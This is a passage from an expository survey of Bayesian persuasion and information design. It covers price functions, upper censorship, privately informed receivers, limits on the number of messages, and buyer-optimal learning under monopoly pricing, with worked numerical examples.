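If u is convex, full disclosure is best. The prior F is a mean-preserving spread of every feasible G, so the expected value of a convex function is at least as large under F as under G. If u is concave, no disclosure is best, because Jensen's inequality gives E[u(M)] ≤ u(μ), where μ is the prior mean. If u is linear, the sender's expected payoff is u(μ) under every signal.

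These answers hold for every prior. Kolotilin (2018), in *Optimal information disclosure*, proves converses when the prior has a continuous, positive density. Full disclosure is then best only if u is convex. No disclosure is best exactly when u is never above its tangent line at μ, a weaker requirement than concavity. For example, let the state be uniform on [0,1] and let u(m) = (m − 1/2)⁴ − (m − 1/2)². The tangent at μ = 1/2 is the horizontal axis and u is never above it, so no disclosure is best, even though u is convex below 0.09 and above 0.91.

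The tangent line matters because the sender can always single out a small group of states near some value r. If the group has probability ε, the estimate after the other message moves away from r by about ε × (r − μ). The sender's expected payoff changes by about

ε × [u(r) − u(μ) − u′(μ)(r − μ)],

and the bracket is the height of u above the tangent line at r. If that height is positive anywhere, some disclosure is better than none.

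### Why the concave envelope is awkward

Kamenica and Gentzkow solve persuasion problems by plotting the sender's payoff against the receiver's whole belief and drawing the *concave envelope*, the lowest concave function that is nowhere below the payoff. Its height at the prior is the most the sender can earn. The prosecutor's payoff is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 from there on, so the envelope rises in a straight line from 0 at belief 0 to 1 at belief 0.5. At the prior of 0.3 its height is 0.6, the conviction rate in that example.

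The envelope is easy to draw with two states, but with 100 states the belief has 99 free coordinates. Kolotilin notes that the method is of limited use when the state is continuous.

The concave envelope of u over posterior means, evaluated at the prior mean, gives only an upper bound on what the sender can earn. Suppose the state is uniform on [0, 1] and the sender earns 1 if the estimate is at least 0.7 and 0 otherwise. The envelope is m/0.7 for m up to 0.7, so its value at the prior mean of 0.5 is about 0.714. To earn that much, the sender would need estimates of 0 and 0.7 with probabilities 2/7 and 5/7, but under a uniform prior no signal produces an estimate of 0 with positive probability.

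The shortcut does work if the estimates it requires are feasible, as they are for the school that places students with two companies. With grade averages rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the school earns 0.9 for an estimate of at least 0.4 but below 0.8, and 1 for an estimate of 0.8 or more. The line 0.8 + 0.25m equals this payoff at 0.4 and 0.8 and is above it elsewhere, so no signal can give the school more than 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.925. The school earns 0.925 with the policy of giving an A to a few of the weakest students as well as the strongest.

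### A price for every state

The straight line in the school's problem is a special case of a *price function*. For a candidate G, this is a convex function p on [0,1] that meets three conditions:

- p(m) ≥ u(m) for every m.
- p(m) = u(m) at every estimate that G produces.
- E[p(M)] = E[p(θ)], so that p has the same expected value under G as under the prior.

If a price function exists, G is optimal. Let M′ be the posterior mean under any other signal. Then

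E[u(M′)] ≤ E[p(M′)] ≤ E[p(θ)] = E[p(M)] = E[u(M)].

The inequalities hold because p is convex and never below u, as in the argument for the estimates 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. The two equalities are the last two conditions on the list. Curello and Sinander credit this test to Dworczak and Martini's *The Simple Economics of Optimal Persuasion* (2019), which describes persuasion as a market in which the sender owns the prior and uses it to buy posterior beliefs at their prices.

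The third condition limits where p can bend. Integrating by parts gives, for smooth p,

E[p(θ)] − E[p(M)] = ∫ p″(x) × (I_F(x) − I_G(x)) dx.

Neither factor is negative, so the two expected values agree only if p is linear on each interval where I_G is below I_F. It can curve or kink only where the constraint I_G(x) ≤ I_F(x) binds or the signal reveals the state. The curvature p″(x) is the constraint's shadow price at x, the rate at which the sender's best payoff would rise if the constraint were loosened there.

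*The persuasion duality* (Dworczak and Kolotilin, 2024) explains the prices using a producer and a wholesaler. The producer owns a stock of states, in the proportions given by the prior, and earns u(m) per unit from any batch of states with average m. The wholesaler offers p(θ) for each unit of state θ and wants to buy the whole stock as cheaply as possible. The producer is willing to sell if no batch would earn more than the wholesaler offers for the states in it. Finding the lowest total offer the producer will accept is the *dual* of the sender's problem, and that total equals the most the producer can earn.

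Kolotilin derives an equivalent test from the joint probabilities of messages and states. His dual has a multiplier for each state, which is its price, and one for each estimate m, which is the slope of a line through (m, u(m)). Dworczak and Kolotilin connect the two versions by showing that p is the highest of these lines at each point, and is therefore convex. If u is differentiable, the line at each estimate the sender uses is tangent to u there.

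### A receiver who accepts at 0.7

The state is again uniform. The receiver accepts a proposal if the posterior mean is at least 0.7, and the sender earns 1 if the receiver accepts. With no disclosure, the posterior mean is 0.5, so the receiver always refuses. With full disclosure, the receiver accepts 30% of the time.

The sender can do better by pooling high states with some below 0.7, as long as their average is at least 0.7. The states above a cutoff c average (1 + c)/2, which equals 0.7 when c = 0.4. If the sender reveals every state below 0.4 and pools the rest, the receiver accepts 60% of the time.

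The price function p(x) = max(0, (x − 0.4)/0.3) proves that 0.6 is the maximum. It is convex, and it is never below the sender's payoff because it is never negative and is at least 1 from 0.7 onward. It equals the payoff at every estimate the signal produces, since both are 0 up to 0.4 and 1 at 0.7. Its expected value under the prior is (0.6²/2)/0.3 = 0.6, which is also the chance of acceptance.

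The same bound follows from considering a buyer who faces a price of 0.4. Estimates that lead to acceptance are at least 0.7, so each gives this buyer a gain of at least 0.3. The buyer's average gain cannot exceed 0.18, the value of knowing the state at that price, so estimates of 0.7 or more occur at most 0.18/0.3 = 60% of the time.

Using a buyer with any other price k below 0.7 also gives a valid but weaker bound, (1 − k)²/2 divided by 0.7 − k.

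| Buyer's price k | Upper bound on the chance of acceptance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.714 |
| 0.2 | 0.640 |
| 0.3 | 0.613 |
| 0.4 | 0.600 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 |
| 0.6 | 0.800 |

The bound at k = 0 is the height of the concave envelope over means. The bound is lowest at k = 0.4, where it equals what the sender can achieve.

The best signal is not unique. The sender earns nothing from any estimate below 0.4, so reporting only whether the state is above 0.4 does equally well. If accepting gives the receiver θ − 0.7, the receiver's average gain is zero under either signal and 0.045 under full disclosure.

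The cutoff depends on the prior. If F(x) = x², the states above 0.25 average 0.7. The receiver then accepts 93.75% of the time, compared with 51% under full disclosure. The price function is max(0, (x − 0.25)/0.45).

If single states have positive probability, the best cutoff may fall on one of them. Suppose the state is 0, 1/2 or 1 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Pooling 1/2 with 1 gives an average of 2/3, below the required 0.7, so without randomizing, the sender can do no better than reveal state 1 and get acceptance 25% of the time. But if the sender adds state 1/2 to the pool only three-quarters of the time, the pool has probability 0.25 + 0.375 = 0.625 and averages exactly 0.7. The price function max(0, (x − 0.5)/0.2) has the same expected value, 0.25 × 2.5 = 0.625, so 0.625 is the maximum probability of acceptance. *On Monotone Persuasion* (Kolotilin, Li and Zapechelnyuk, 2024)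 studies this need for randomization under discrete priors.

### When a price function exists

A signal that has a price function is optimal, even if the payoff jumps, as in the example. Dworczak and Kolotilin show that, for any bounded, upper semicontinuous payoff, functions like p give upper bounds arbitrarily close to the sender's best payoff. But there may be no function whose bound equals that payoff, so an optimal signal may not have a price function.

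For example, suppose the receiver accepts only if the estimate is exactly 1. Under a uniform prior this never happens, so the best payoff is 0. A buyer with price k gives the bound (1 − k)/2, which approaches 0 as k approaches 1, but the price function becomes steeper without limit. Dworczak and Kolotilin require prices to be *Lipschitz*, meaning that their slope is bounded, and no Lipschitz price function gives a bound of 0. (A function that is 0 below 1 and jumps to 1 at the end would do, but it is not Lipschitz.)

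They prove that Lipschitz prices exist exactly when the sender's best payoff has *bounded steepness* at the prior. This means that moving a little probability a short distance raises the best payoff by at most a fixed multiple of the probability times the distance. The example violates this condition because moving probability ε from just below 1 to exactly 1 raises the best payoff by ε, however short the move.

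Bounded steepness is hard to check directly because it concerns the solution rather than the payoff. Dworczak and Kolotilin therefore give a simpler sufficient condition, that u is Lipschitz, which guarantees that every optimal signal has a price function. This condition is stronger than necessary when the state is a single number, as the threshold at 0.7 illustrates, and they credit Dizdar and Kováč with a weaker condition for that case.

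### Revealing low states and pooling high ones

The best signal for the threshold at 0.7 has a form that is optimal for a class of payoffs. A payoff is *S-shaped* if it is convex up to some point and concave from there on. In *Censorship as optimal persuasion*, Kolotilin, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2022) prove that a sender with a smooth S-shaped payoff can always do best by revealing the states below a cutoff and pooling the rest, whatever the density of the prior. They call this *upper censorship*. If the payoff is not S-shaped, upper censorship is suboptimal for some prior.

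Let c be the cutoff and m_c the average of the states above it. Raising c slightly removes the states near c from the pool. On each of them the sender loses u(m_c) − u(c). The average of the pool rises, which is worth u′(m_c) × (m_c − c) for each state removed. At the best cutoff, if it is strictly between 0 and 1, the two effects balance:

u(m_c) − u(c) = u′(m_c) × (m_c − c).

In other words, the tangent to u at m_c passes through the curve again at c.

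The price function p equals u up to c and follows this tangent from c onward. Where u is concave, it lies on or below the tangent. Between c and the point where u turns concave, u is convex and lies on or below the tangent at both ends, so it also does in between. So p is never below u. It is also convex, because u is convex up to c and the tangent is at least as steep as u at c. The expected value of p is the same under G and F because the sender reveals the states below c and p is linear above c.

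Kolotilin and colleagues apply the result to a government that decides which media outlets may operate. Each outlet has a standard and praises the government only when the state is above it. A citizen with cost r supports the government if their estimate of the state is at least r, so u(m) is the share of citizens with costs up to m. This function is S-shaped if the density of costs has a single peak.

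Suppose this density rises in a straight line from 0 to a peak at 1/2 and falls symmetrically back to 0. Then u(m) is 2m² up to 1/2 and 1 − 2(1 − m)² above. With a uniform state, the tangent condition gives a cutoff of about 0.227 and a pool average of about 0.613. The government permits outlets with standards up to 0.227 and bans the more demanding ones. Whenever the state is above 0.227, every remaining outlet praises the government and 70% of citizens support it. Average support is 55%, compared with 50% under either a free press or a total ban.

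The government has to choose its policy before it knows the state. If it chose afterward, a ban would itself be informative, and Kolotilin and colleagues note that citizens would learn the state in full.

Suppose a government also cares about its citizens, so that its payoff is the share of supporters plus ρ times the citizens' average gain. Let g be the density of costs. Then u″(m) = g′(m) + ρg(m). Kolotilin and colleagues show that u is S-shaped for every weight ρ exactly when the ratio g′/g never increases. If the ratio is a constant −λ, then u is convex for ρ above λ, and the government reveals everything. For ρ below λ, u is concave, and the government reveals nothing. Revealing either everything or nothing is optimal for every prior and every weight only when g is exponential.

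If u is concave, then convex, then concave again, Kolotilin gives exact conditions under which the sender should pool the states at each end and reveal those in the middle. The price function is then a tangent line, u itself, and another tangent line. In other cases the two pools meet at a cutoff. If one straight line touches both humps of u and the sender can feasibly induce only the two estimates where it touches, the sender does so, which is a case of bi-pooling.

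### Which changes in payoff lead to more disclosure

In the threshold example, lowering the bar from 0.7 to 0.6 lowers the cutoff from 0.4 to 0.2, so a sender who faces a more willing receiver reveals less. Kolotilin and colleagues prove more generally that, with S-shaped payoffs, the sender reveals less after becoming more risk averse or after the payoff curve shifts to the left, as happens when citizens' costs fall.

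Curello and Sinander look for the weakest condition under which replacing payoff u with payoff v makes the sender reveal more under every prior. Their basic notion compares each payoff with its chords, the straight lines joining two points on its curve. The payoff v is *coarsely more convex* than u if, whenever u is nowhere above its chord between two points, v is also nowhere above its own chord between them, and is strictly below it wherever u is strictly below its chord. Adding a convex function to u, or applying an increasing convex function to u, makes it coarsely more convex.

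Suppose the sender in the threshold example also cares about the receiver's gain, so the payoff is 1 from acceptance plus the convex term ρ × max(m − 0.7, 0). For ρ up to 10/3, the cutoff remains at 0.4 because the old price function is still at least as high as the payoff everywhere. At ρ = 5, the price function becomes max(0, 5(x − 0.5)), and pooling the states above 0.5 is optimal. The receiver then accepts only half the time but gains 0.025 on average instead of nothing.

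Curello and Sinander's first theorem is that a sender whose payoff becomes coarsely more convex never switches to a strictly less informative distribution, where a mean-preserving spread is more informative. Conversely, if a change in payoff never causes such a switch under any prior, it must make the payoff coarsely more convex. The first result is easiest to see when the new payoff v is the old payoff u plus a convex function. That function adds at least as much to the expected payoff from a distribution as to the expected payoff from any mean-preserving contraction of it, so a sender who preferred the more informative of the two still does.

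The new distribution may be neither more nor less informative than the old one, so the theorem does not imply that the sender reveals more. Let the state be uniform, and let u(m) be minus the squared distance from m to the nearer of 1/4 and 3/4. The sender earns the maximum payoff of 0 by reporting only whether the state is above 1/2. Adding the convex function 2 × max(1/2 − m, 0)², which raises the payoff from estimates below 1/2, makes the payoff S-shaped. The tangent condition then gives a cutoff of 3/7, so the sender reveals every state below 3/7 and pools the rest at 5/7.

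The receiver now learns more about low states but can no longer tell whether a state above 3/7 is also above 1/2. Under the old payoff, the sender could use states just below 1/2 to raise the low estimate to 1/4. Once the sender wants to reveal low states, it gets a higher payoff from putting those just below 1/2 in the high pool, even though this lowers the pool's average from 3/4 to 5/7.

The example depends on the valley between the two humps of u. Curello and Sinander's second theorem concerns smooth payoffs made of finitely many convex and concave pieces. Such a payoff has the *crater property* if, wherever it is concave, then convex, then concave, any tangent in the first concave part and any tangent in the second cross at or below the curve. If u has this property, every coarsely more convex payoff leads to more disclosure under every prior. If it does not, this fails for some coarsely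 more convex payoff and some prior.

S-shaped payoffs have the crater property because they have no such valley. Payoffs that are convex, then concave, then convex also have it. In the example with two humps, the property fails because the tangents at 0.2 and 0.8 cross at 1/2 at a height of 0.0275, which is above u(1/2) = −0.0625. The theorem strengthens the earlier result on risk aversion because it restricts the shape of only the original payoff. The new payoff can be any smooth one that is coarsely more convex.

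The theorem is not symmetric. Making the payoff less convex is guaranteed to reduce disclosure under every prior only if the original payoff is convex throughout or concave throughout, in which case the sender starts with full disclosure or none.

Curello and Sinander apply their results to a model by Zapechelnyuk in which a regulator designs quality ratings for a producer. If the producer's efficiency has a single-peaked distribution, the regulator's payoff has the crater property, and ratings should become more informative when quality becomes costlier to produce. They also consider a person who chooses how much to learn about the state. The person's payoff is the benefit of an estimate minus its cost, both convex. When information becomes less costly, this payoff becomes coarsely more convex, so the person does not learn strictly less. With two states, the person learns more. With three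 or more, a difference of two convex functions can have almost any shape, so the crater property may fail and the person may learn different things rather than more.

Curello and Sinander prove that no change from one continuous prior with full support on [0,1] to another makes every sender disclose more.

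## What changes when the receiver has private information or signals are restricted?

The sender in the threshold example knew that the receiver accepts when their estimate is 0.7 or more. Often only the receiver knows this threshold. The sender could ask for it and choose a signal to suit the answer, but the receiver may lie to get a more useful signal. In *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver*, Kolotilin and colleagues work out whether asking benefits the sender.

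### Asking for the threshold

In one model, the receiver accepts or refuses, and accepting yields θ − r, where θ is the state and r is a threshold that only the receiver knows. The threshold is independent of the state. The sender earns 1 if the receiver accepts, possibly plus a multiple of the receiver's gain. The sender can commit to one public signal, or ask for r and tailor the signal to the answer. Tailoring is equivalent to offering a menu of signals, because the receiver can pick any of them by reporting the matching threshold.

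Suppose the state is uniform on [0,1] and r is 0.6 or 0.7 with equal probability. A sender who could observe r would pool the states above 0.2 for a receiver with r = 0.6, and those above 0.4 for a receiver with r = 0.7. The two receivers would accept 80% and 60% of the time, or 70% on average. But if the sender offers these two signals as a menu, the receiver with r = 0.6 prefers the one meant for r = 0.7, which is worth 0.6 × (0.7 − 0.6) = 0.06 to this receiver, while the signal meant for r = 0.6 is worth nothing.

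To prevent the lie, the sender has to make the signal meant for the 0.6 receiver worth at least 0.06 to that receiver as well. If that receiver accepts in a share q of states, the signal is worth at most q × (0.4 − q/2), which it reaches when these are the highest states. This is at least 0.06 only if q is at most 0.6, so the receiver accepts in at most 60% of states. The sender can get the same 60% from both receivers by publicly announcing whether the state is above 0.4.

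The general argument uses the payoff curve from the discussion of feasible distributions. If a public signal gives the posterior mean M the distribution G, a receiver with threshold r expects

U(r) = E[max(M − r, 0)] = ∫ᵣ¹ (1 − G(x)) dx.

The slope of U at r is minus the probability of acceptance. A curve is achievable exactly when it is convex and lies between the no-disclosure and full-disclosure curves.

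A receiver with a menu picks the signal whose curve is highest at their own r, so the menu's payoff curve is the maximum of several achievable curves. That maximum is convex and between the bounds, so some public signal has the same curve. The slopes are then the same too, so each receiver accepts equally often. Where the curve has a kink, the receiver is indifferent and can accept as often as under the menu. The sender's expected payoff from each receiver depends only on the height and slope of the curve, so the sender gains nothing by offering a menu instead of a single public signal.

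For example, suppose the menu contains two reports, one on whether a uniform state is above 0.3 and one on whether it is above 0.6. The receiver picks the report whose cutoff is nearer to r, so the choice switches at r = 0.45. Now suppose the sender publishes both reports. States between 0.3 and 0.6 average 0.45, so a receiver accepts in that range only if r is at most 0.45. Every receiver therefore makes the same decision as with the menu.

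Kolotilin and colleagues apply this to a government that censors the media. The government would not gain by limiting each citizen to one outlet of their choice and stopping citizens from talking to each other.

The public signal matches the menu's acceptance rates on average, but not necessarily in each state. Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues (2017) show in *Supplement to “Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver”* that a public signal can match a menu in every state if and only if, in each state, receivers with higher thresholds accept no more often than those with lower thresholds. When payoffs are linear in the state, matching the averages is enough for the public signal to do as well as the menu. With nonlinear payoffs and three or more states, it may not be enough, and a menu can beat every public signal.

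### Three actions

The equivalence also fails when the receiver has more than two actions, as with the firm that can do nothing, build a small plant or build a large one. Under a public signal, the firm's expected payoff is the sum of the payoff curve's heights at two cutoffs, one for the small plant and a higher one for the extra capacity. A firm offered a menu of signals picks the one with the largest sum. There may be no single curve that gives these largest sums, so the argument for two actions no longer works.

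The supplement gives an example in which the sender profits from this. Suppose the state is uniform, firm A's cutoffs are 0.3 and 0.6, and firm B's are 0.4 and 0.75. The firm is B with probability 0.6. A promoter who doesn't know which firm it is earns 1 if the firm builds the large plant and nothing otherwise. The best public signal pools the states above 0.5, which average 0.75, so either firm builds the large plant half the time. The price function max(0, (x − 0.5)/0.25) shows that no public signal does better.

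The promoter can do better with this menu:

| Meant for | Message 1 | Message 2 | Message 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 0.46 to 1 | 0.3 to 0.4 | all other states |
| Firm B | 0.5 to 1 | 0.46 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.46 |

Firm A's signal leads it to build too large a plant when the state is between 0.46 and 0.5, which lowers its average payoff by 0.0048. But firm A also learns when the state is between 0.3 and 0.4, where a small plant is worthwhile, and this raises its average payoff by 0.005. Firm A therefore picks its own signal and builds large 54% of the time. Firm B earns 0.1782 from either signal, so it is willing to take its own, and it builds large 50% of the time. The promoter's average rises from 0.5 to 0.516. The promoter gets firm A to accept its signal by including information about low states that firm B cannot use.

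### Nested partitions

Candogan and Strack solve the problem for any finite number of types, many actions and one or more agents, assuming payoffs are linear in the state. An agent's type is their private information, such as a taste or a cost.

They prove that some optimal mechanism sends, for each reported type, one message in each state, with no randomness, and that the sets of states that lead to each message are *laminar*. This means that the smallest intervals containing any two of these sets are either nested or separate. In Firm A's signal, for example, the smallest interval around the third set runs from 0 to 0.46 and contains the second set, while the first set lies apart from both. If there are finitely many actions, two endpoints per action are enough to describe such a signal.

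With a single agent who has one of n types, every state is either revealed exactly or lies in an interval with at most n + 2 messages. Without private information the limit is two, because with three estimates in an interval the sender can shift probability among them while keeping the mean. Truthful reporting adds n constraints on the signal meant for a given type: that type must not prefer another signal, and none of the other n − 1 types may prefer this one. Each constraint is linear in the probabilities of the estimates. With k estimates in an interval, the sender has k − 2 independent ways to shift probability while keeping the total and the mean, and each constraint can rule out one of them. If k is above n + 2, at least one shift remains, and the sender can follow it in a direction that does not lower its payoff until one estimate has zero probability.

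With several agents, an agent's recommendation may depend on what the others reported, so it doesn't reveal the underlying estimate. The mechanism must also deter each agent from replacing any recommended action with another. The bound therefore rises to 2 plus, for each agent, the number of types times the square of the number of actions. For two firms with two possible costs and three possible output levels, the bound is 38. It adds no restriction there, because the firms have only nine combinations of outputs.

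Candogan and Strack solve this case numerically, with the level of demand as the state. In their computation, the sum of profit and consumer surplus is lowest when the mediator tells the firms nothing about demand or each other's costs.

### How much asking can gain

In another of their examples, a seller controls information about quality θ, which is uniform on [0,1]. Each unit costs 10/3, and the seller wants to sell as many as possible. The buyer values the first unit at 4(t + θ) and the second at 3(t + θ), and never wants a third. The taste t is 0.3, 0.45 or 0.6 with equal probability.

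The best public signal reports only whether quality is above 1/15. If it is, the buyer's estimate of quality is 8/15, and a buyer with the highest taste takes two units while any other buyer takes one. With this signal the seller sells 56/45, or about 1.24, units on average. It could sell about 1.47 if it could observe the buyer's taste. Candogan and Strack show that the seller sells strictly more by asking the buyer's taste than by using any public signal.

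Under the optimal mechanism, the buyer with the lowest taste buys nothing in both the worst states and the very best ones. Including some excellent states in the "buy nothing" message makes that buyer's signal less attractive to buyers with higher tastes, who would otherwise claim to have a low taste. At quality levels between 0.79 and 0.83, the buyers with the lowest and highest tastes buy two units, and the buyer in between buys one.

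In the worst case the gain from asking the receiver for its type is much larger. If there are n types and the sender's payoff is never negative, some public signal earns at least 1/n of the optimum, because the sender can show everyone the signal meant for the type that contributes most to the optimum. Candogan and Strack prove that this bound is tight with an example in which all types have the same preferences but the sender wants each type to take a different action. The types are indifferent among the signals on the menu, so each is willing to take the one meant for it and does what the sender wants. Under a public signal all types see the same message, and only one of them can take the action intended for it.

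### Minimum and maximum informativeness

Restrictions may also come from outside. A regulator might require a minimum of disclosure, and a privacy rule might set a maximum. If L is the least informative distribution of estimates allowed and H the most informative, the candidate G must satisfy

I_L(x) ≤ I_G(x) ≤ I_H(x) for every x,

and all three must have the prior mean. The feasible curves now lie in a narrower band.

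If the only restriction is a maximum, H, the same method works with H in place of the prior. Kolotilin and colleagues make this substitution when there are only finitely many media outlets. They treat the citizen's estimate after hearing every outlet as the state, since no censorship policy can reveal more than that.

Requiring a minimum amount of information changes the problem. *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* characterizes the extreme points when both limits apply and H is continuous. For an extreme point G, each part of the curve I_G either follows one of the two limits or is straight. A straight piece is either tangent to the upper limit at one end or a chord whose ends each lie on the lower limit or meet a tangent piece. Without a minimum, the lower limit is the no-disclosure curve, which bends only at the prior mean. With a minimum, the lower limit can be curved or bend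 at several points, and I_G may follow it there.

The paper also proves that, for a sender with an S-shaped payoff, a higher minimum on disclosure shrinks the set of states that the sender pools. Take the government whose best policy was to reveal states up to 0.227 and pool the rest, for average support of 55%. Suppose a law requires it to disclose at least whether the state is above 1/2. The government then solves a separate problem on each side of 1/2. Its payoff is convex below 1/2, so it reveals those states, and concave above 1/2, so it pools those. Average support falls to 52%, still above the 50% under a free press. A law that required it to disclose at least whether the state is above 0.227 would change nothing, because it already does so.

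Some rules set a minimum on the receiver's average payoff instead of on the whole curve. If the receiver's threshold is known, this adds one linear constraint, so by Candogan and Strack's result the sender needs at most three estimates in any interval.

### A limit on the number of messages

When a sender can use at most K messages, as with a grading scale or a traffic-light label, the feasible distributions of estimates do not form a convex set. With two messages, a sender can produce equally likely estimates of 0.3 and 0.7, or a certain estimate of 0.5, but a mixture of these two distributions has three possible estimates. The usual argument that some extreme point is optimal therefore does not apply directly.

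Chen and colleagues prove that an optimal distribution still exists among the extreme points and has at most two estimates in each interval. The proof rules out a third by moving probability only among estimates already in use, so it never needs another message.

How much the sender loses from a limit on the number of messages depends on the payoff. If the state is uniform and the sender earns the squared distance of the estimate from 1/2, equal intervals are best, and two messages give 75% of the payoff from full disclosure, three give 89% and four give 94%. But no fixed share of the unrestricted payoff is guaranteed for every payoff function, according to a result by Zhao and coauthors that Chen and colleagues cite. For example, divide the uniform state into the intervals from 1/2 to 1, 1/4 to 1/2, 1/8 to 1/4 and so on, and let the sender earn 2, 4, 8 and so on at their midpoints and nothing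 elsewhere. Using a separate message for each of n intervals earns n on average. A lemma by Bacchiocchi and colleagues limits the probability of an estimate m to the smaller of 2m and 2(1 − m), so each message adds at most 3 to the average payoff, and K messages earn at most 3K, however large n is.

Aybas and Turkel (2019), in *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, prove that moving from k messages to k + 1 adds at most 2/(k − 1) times the value attainable with k. A third message can thus at most triple the sender's payoff, and a fourth can at most double it. The product of these factors grows without bound as messages are added, so the result is consistent with the example.

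A sender who must also use plain cutoffs, with one message per interval of states, may lose more. Chen and colleagues show that this requirement causes no further loss if the payoff is convex, concave or S-shaped. For other payoffs, the guarantee of one-half mentioned earlier has a short proof. Wherever the optimal signal sends two messages in an interval, a single cutoff can produce the more valuable of the two estimates at least as often, with the same number of messages.

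Under a uniform prior, two messages still guarantee only half, as an example similar to those of Bacchiocchi and colleagues shows. Suppose the sender earns 1 at the estimates 0.26 and 0.74 and nothing elsewhere. An unrestricted signal with two messages earns 1, because the estimates are less than 0.5 apart. A signal with one cutoff can produce only one of the two estimates, so it earns at most 0.52. With a third message, the sender can cut at 0.52 and 0.96, which produces both estimates and earns 0.96.

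The two-thirds guarantee for three or more messages took longer to prove. Chen and colleagues had proved it for general payoffs only by allowing the cutoff rule 50% more messages, because they split each interval with two estimates into three. Bacchiocchi and colleagues avoid the extra messages by averaging over many cutoff rules, chosen so that each estimate keeps at least two-thirds of its probability on average. At least one of these rules must do as well as the average. Finding the best cutoff rule is NP-hard, so a fast method for every case is unlikely to exist, but Chen and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that achieves the guaranteed half when the payoff function is piecewise Lipschitz.

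## How much can information change prices and profits in a market?

A better signal never hurts a buyer when the price is fixed, but a seller who sets the price may charge a better-informed buyer more. In *Buyer-Optimal Learning and Monopoly Pricing*, Roesler and Szentes (2017) study which signal is best for a buyer when the price responds to it.

### A price that responds to the signal

Their model has one buyer, one seller and one good that costs the seller nothing. The state is the buyer's value for the good, a number between 0 and 1. The seller knows which signal the buyer has but not which message arrived, and sets one price. The buyer accepts if the posterior mean M is at least the price.

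At a price p, the seller earns on average p times the probability that M is at least p, and the buyer gains on average E[max(M − p, 0)]. Both amounts depend on the signal only through G, the distribution of M, so choosing the best signal means choosing the best distribution among those that pass the integral test.

With a uniform prior, several signals give the following results.

| What the buyer learns | Price | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
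|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Whether the value is above 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0 |
| The value itself | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Whether the value is above 0.618 | 0.309 | 0.309 | 0.191 |
| The best signal for the buyer | 0.204 | 0.204 | 0.296 |

A buyer who learns nothing will pay up to 0.5, so the seller charges 0.5 and the buyer gains nothing. The buyer does no better by learning only whether the value is above or below 0.5. The seller could charge 0.25 and always sell, but earns more by charging 0.75 and selling half the time. Anyone who buys at 0.75 is then paying their full estimate of the good's value.

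Moving the cutoff to 0.618 makes the estimates 0.309 and 0.809, which changes the seller's choice. At the higher price, the seller makes a sale 38.2% of the time and earns 0.309 on average, the same as from always selling at the lower price. Roesler and Szentes look for the best outcome for the buyer, so they let the seller pick the lower price when the two are equally profitable. A slightly lower cutoff would make the seller strictly prefer the higher price, and a higher cutoff would raise the lower estimate and therefore the price.

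### Why the best signal leaves the seller indifferent

Under the last signal in the table, this balance holds over a range of prices. Suppose the seller's highest possible profit under some signal is π. No price p earns more than π, so the probability of a sale at p is at most π/p.

A distribution can reach this limit at every price from π up to some number B. Its distribution function is then 1 − π/s for s between π and B, and the remaining probability, π/B, is at B. This is a truncated Pareto distribution. The demand it produces is *unit-elastic*, which means that raising the price by 1% lowers sales by about 1% and leaves revenue unchanged. Roesler and Szentes show that exactly one B gives this distribution the same mean as the prior.

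The new distribution is a mean-preserving contraction of the old one. Below B, it produces a sale at least as often at every price, so its distribution function and the integral of that function are no larger than the old ones. From B onward, the new distribution function is 1, so the gap between the two integrals shrinks, and it reaches zero at the upper end because the means are equal. Since the old distribution passed the test against the prior, the new one does too.

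The seller earns π from any price between π and B. At the price π the buyer always buys, so total surplus is the prior mean μ and the buyer gets μ − π. Under the original signal the seller also earned π and total surplus was at most μ, so the buyer got at most μ − π. The buyer's best signal is therefore the truncated Pareto distribution with the smallest feasible π, which Roesler and Szentes call p*. This signal also gives the seller the lowest profit that any signal allows.

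*Robust Mechanisms Under Common Valuation* (2016) gives the intuition that if the seller strictly preferred one price, a small change to the buyer's signal could lower the seller's revenue and raise the buyer's gain without changing that preference.

This solution has infinitely many estimates in one interval, whereas a sender whose payoff is linear in G never needs more than two. The difference arises because the seller can change the price, so each possible price adds a separate constraint that it earn no more than π.

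### The lowest price that passes the test

Only the integral conditions stop π from falling to zero. For a truncated Pareto distribution, the mean is π + π ln(B/π), and between π and B the integrated function is

I_G(x) = x − π − π ln(x/π).

With a uniform prior, the mean must be 1/2 and I_G(x) can't exceed x²/2. The gap x²/2 − I_G(x) has slope x − 1 + π/x, so for π below 1/4 it has a local minimum at the larger solution of x(1 − x) = π.

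At π = 0.22 the smallest gap is 0.019, at x = 0.673, so the distribution is feasible. At π = 0.19 the smallest gap is −0.018, at x = 0.745, so no signal produces the distribution. The smallest gap is zero at about π = 0.2037, where B is about 0.87 and the constraint binds at x = 0.715.

The buyer then buys at 0.204 whatever the message, even though the good is worth less than that about one time in five. The signal never improves the decision to buy, and it helps the buyer only by creating a demand curve that makes a low price worthwhile for the seller. If the buyer learned the value exactly, they would avoid the bad purchases, but the seller would raise the price to 0.50 and the buyer's average gain would fall from 0.296 to 0.125.

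Other signals can be equally good for the buyer, but under all of them the price is p*, trade always occurs, and the distribution of estimates is a mean-preserving spread of the truncated Pareto. If the buyer's value can be negative or the seller has a cost, the best signal may add a single estimate below the price, and a buyer with that estimate declines to buy. Trade is then usually inefficient, because the buyer sometimes buys a good that is worth more to the seller.

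### The triangle of possible payoffs

Roesler and Szentes also find every combination of payoffs that some signal can produce. The buyer's gain is at least zero, the seller's profit is at least p*, and the two add up to at most μ. These combinations form a triangle. For the uniform prior, its corners, written as (buyer's gain, seller's profit), are (0, 0.20), (0, 0.50) and (0.30, 0.20).

Every point inside the triangle is achievable. For each π between p* and μ, a feasible truncated Pareto distribution makes the seller indifferent among all prices from π to B. The buyer gains μ − π if the seller charges π, nothing if the seller charges B, and every amount in between at the prices in between. At the corner (0, 0.20), for example, the seller charges 0.87 and sells 23% of the time. If the buyer knows the value, the outcome is (0.125, 0.25), which is well inside the triangle because half of all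 possible trades don't happen.

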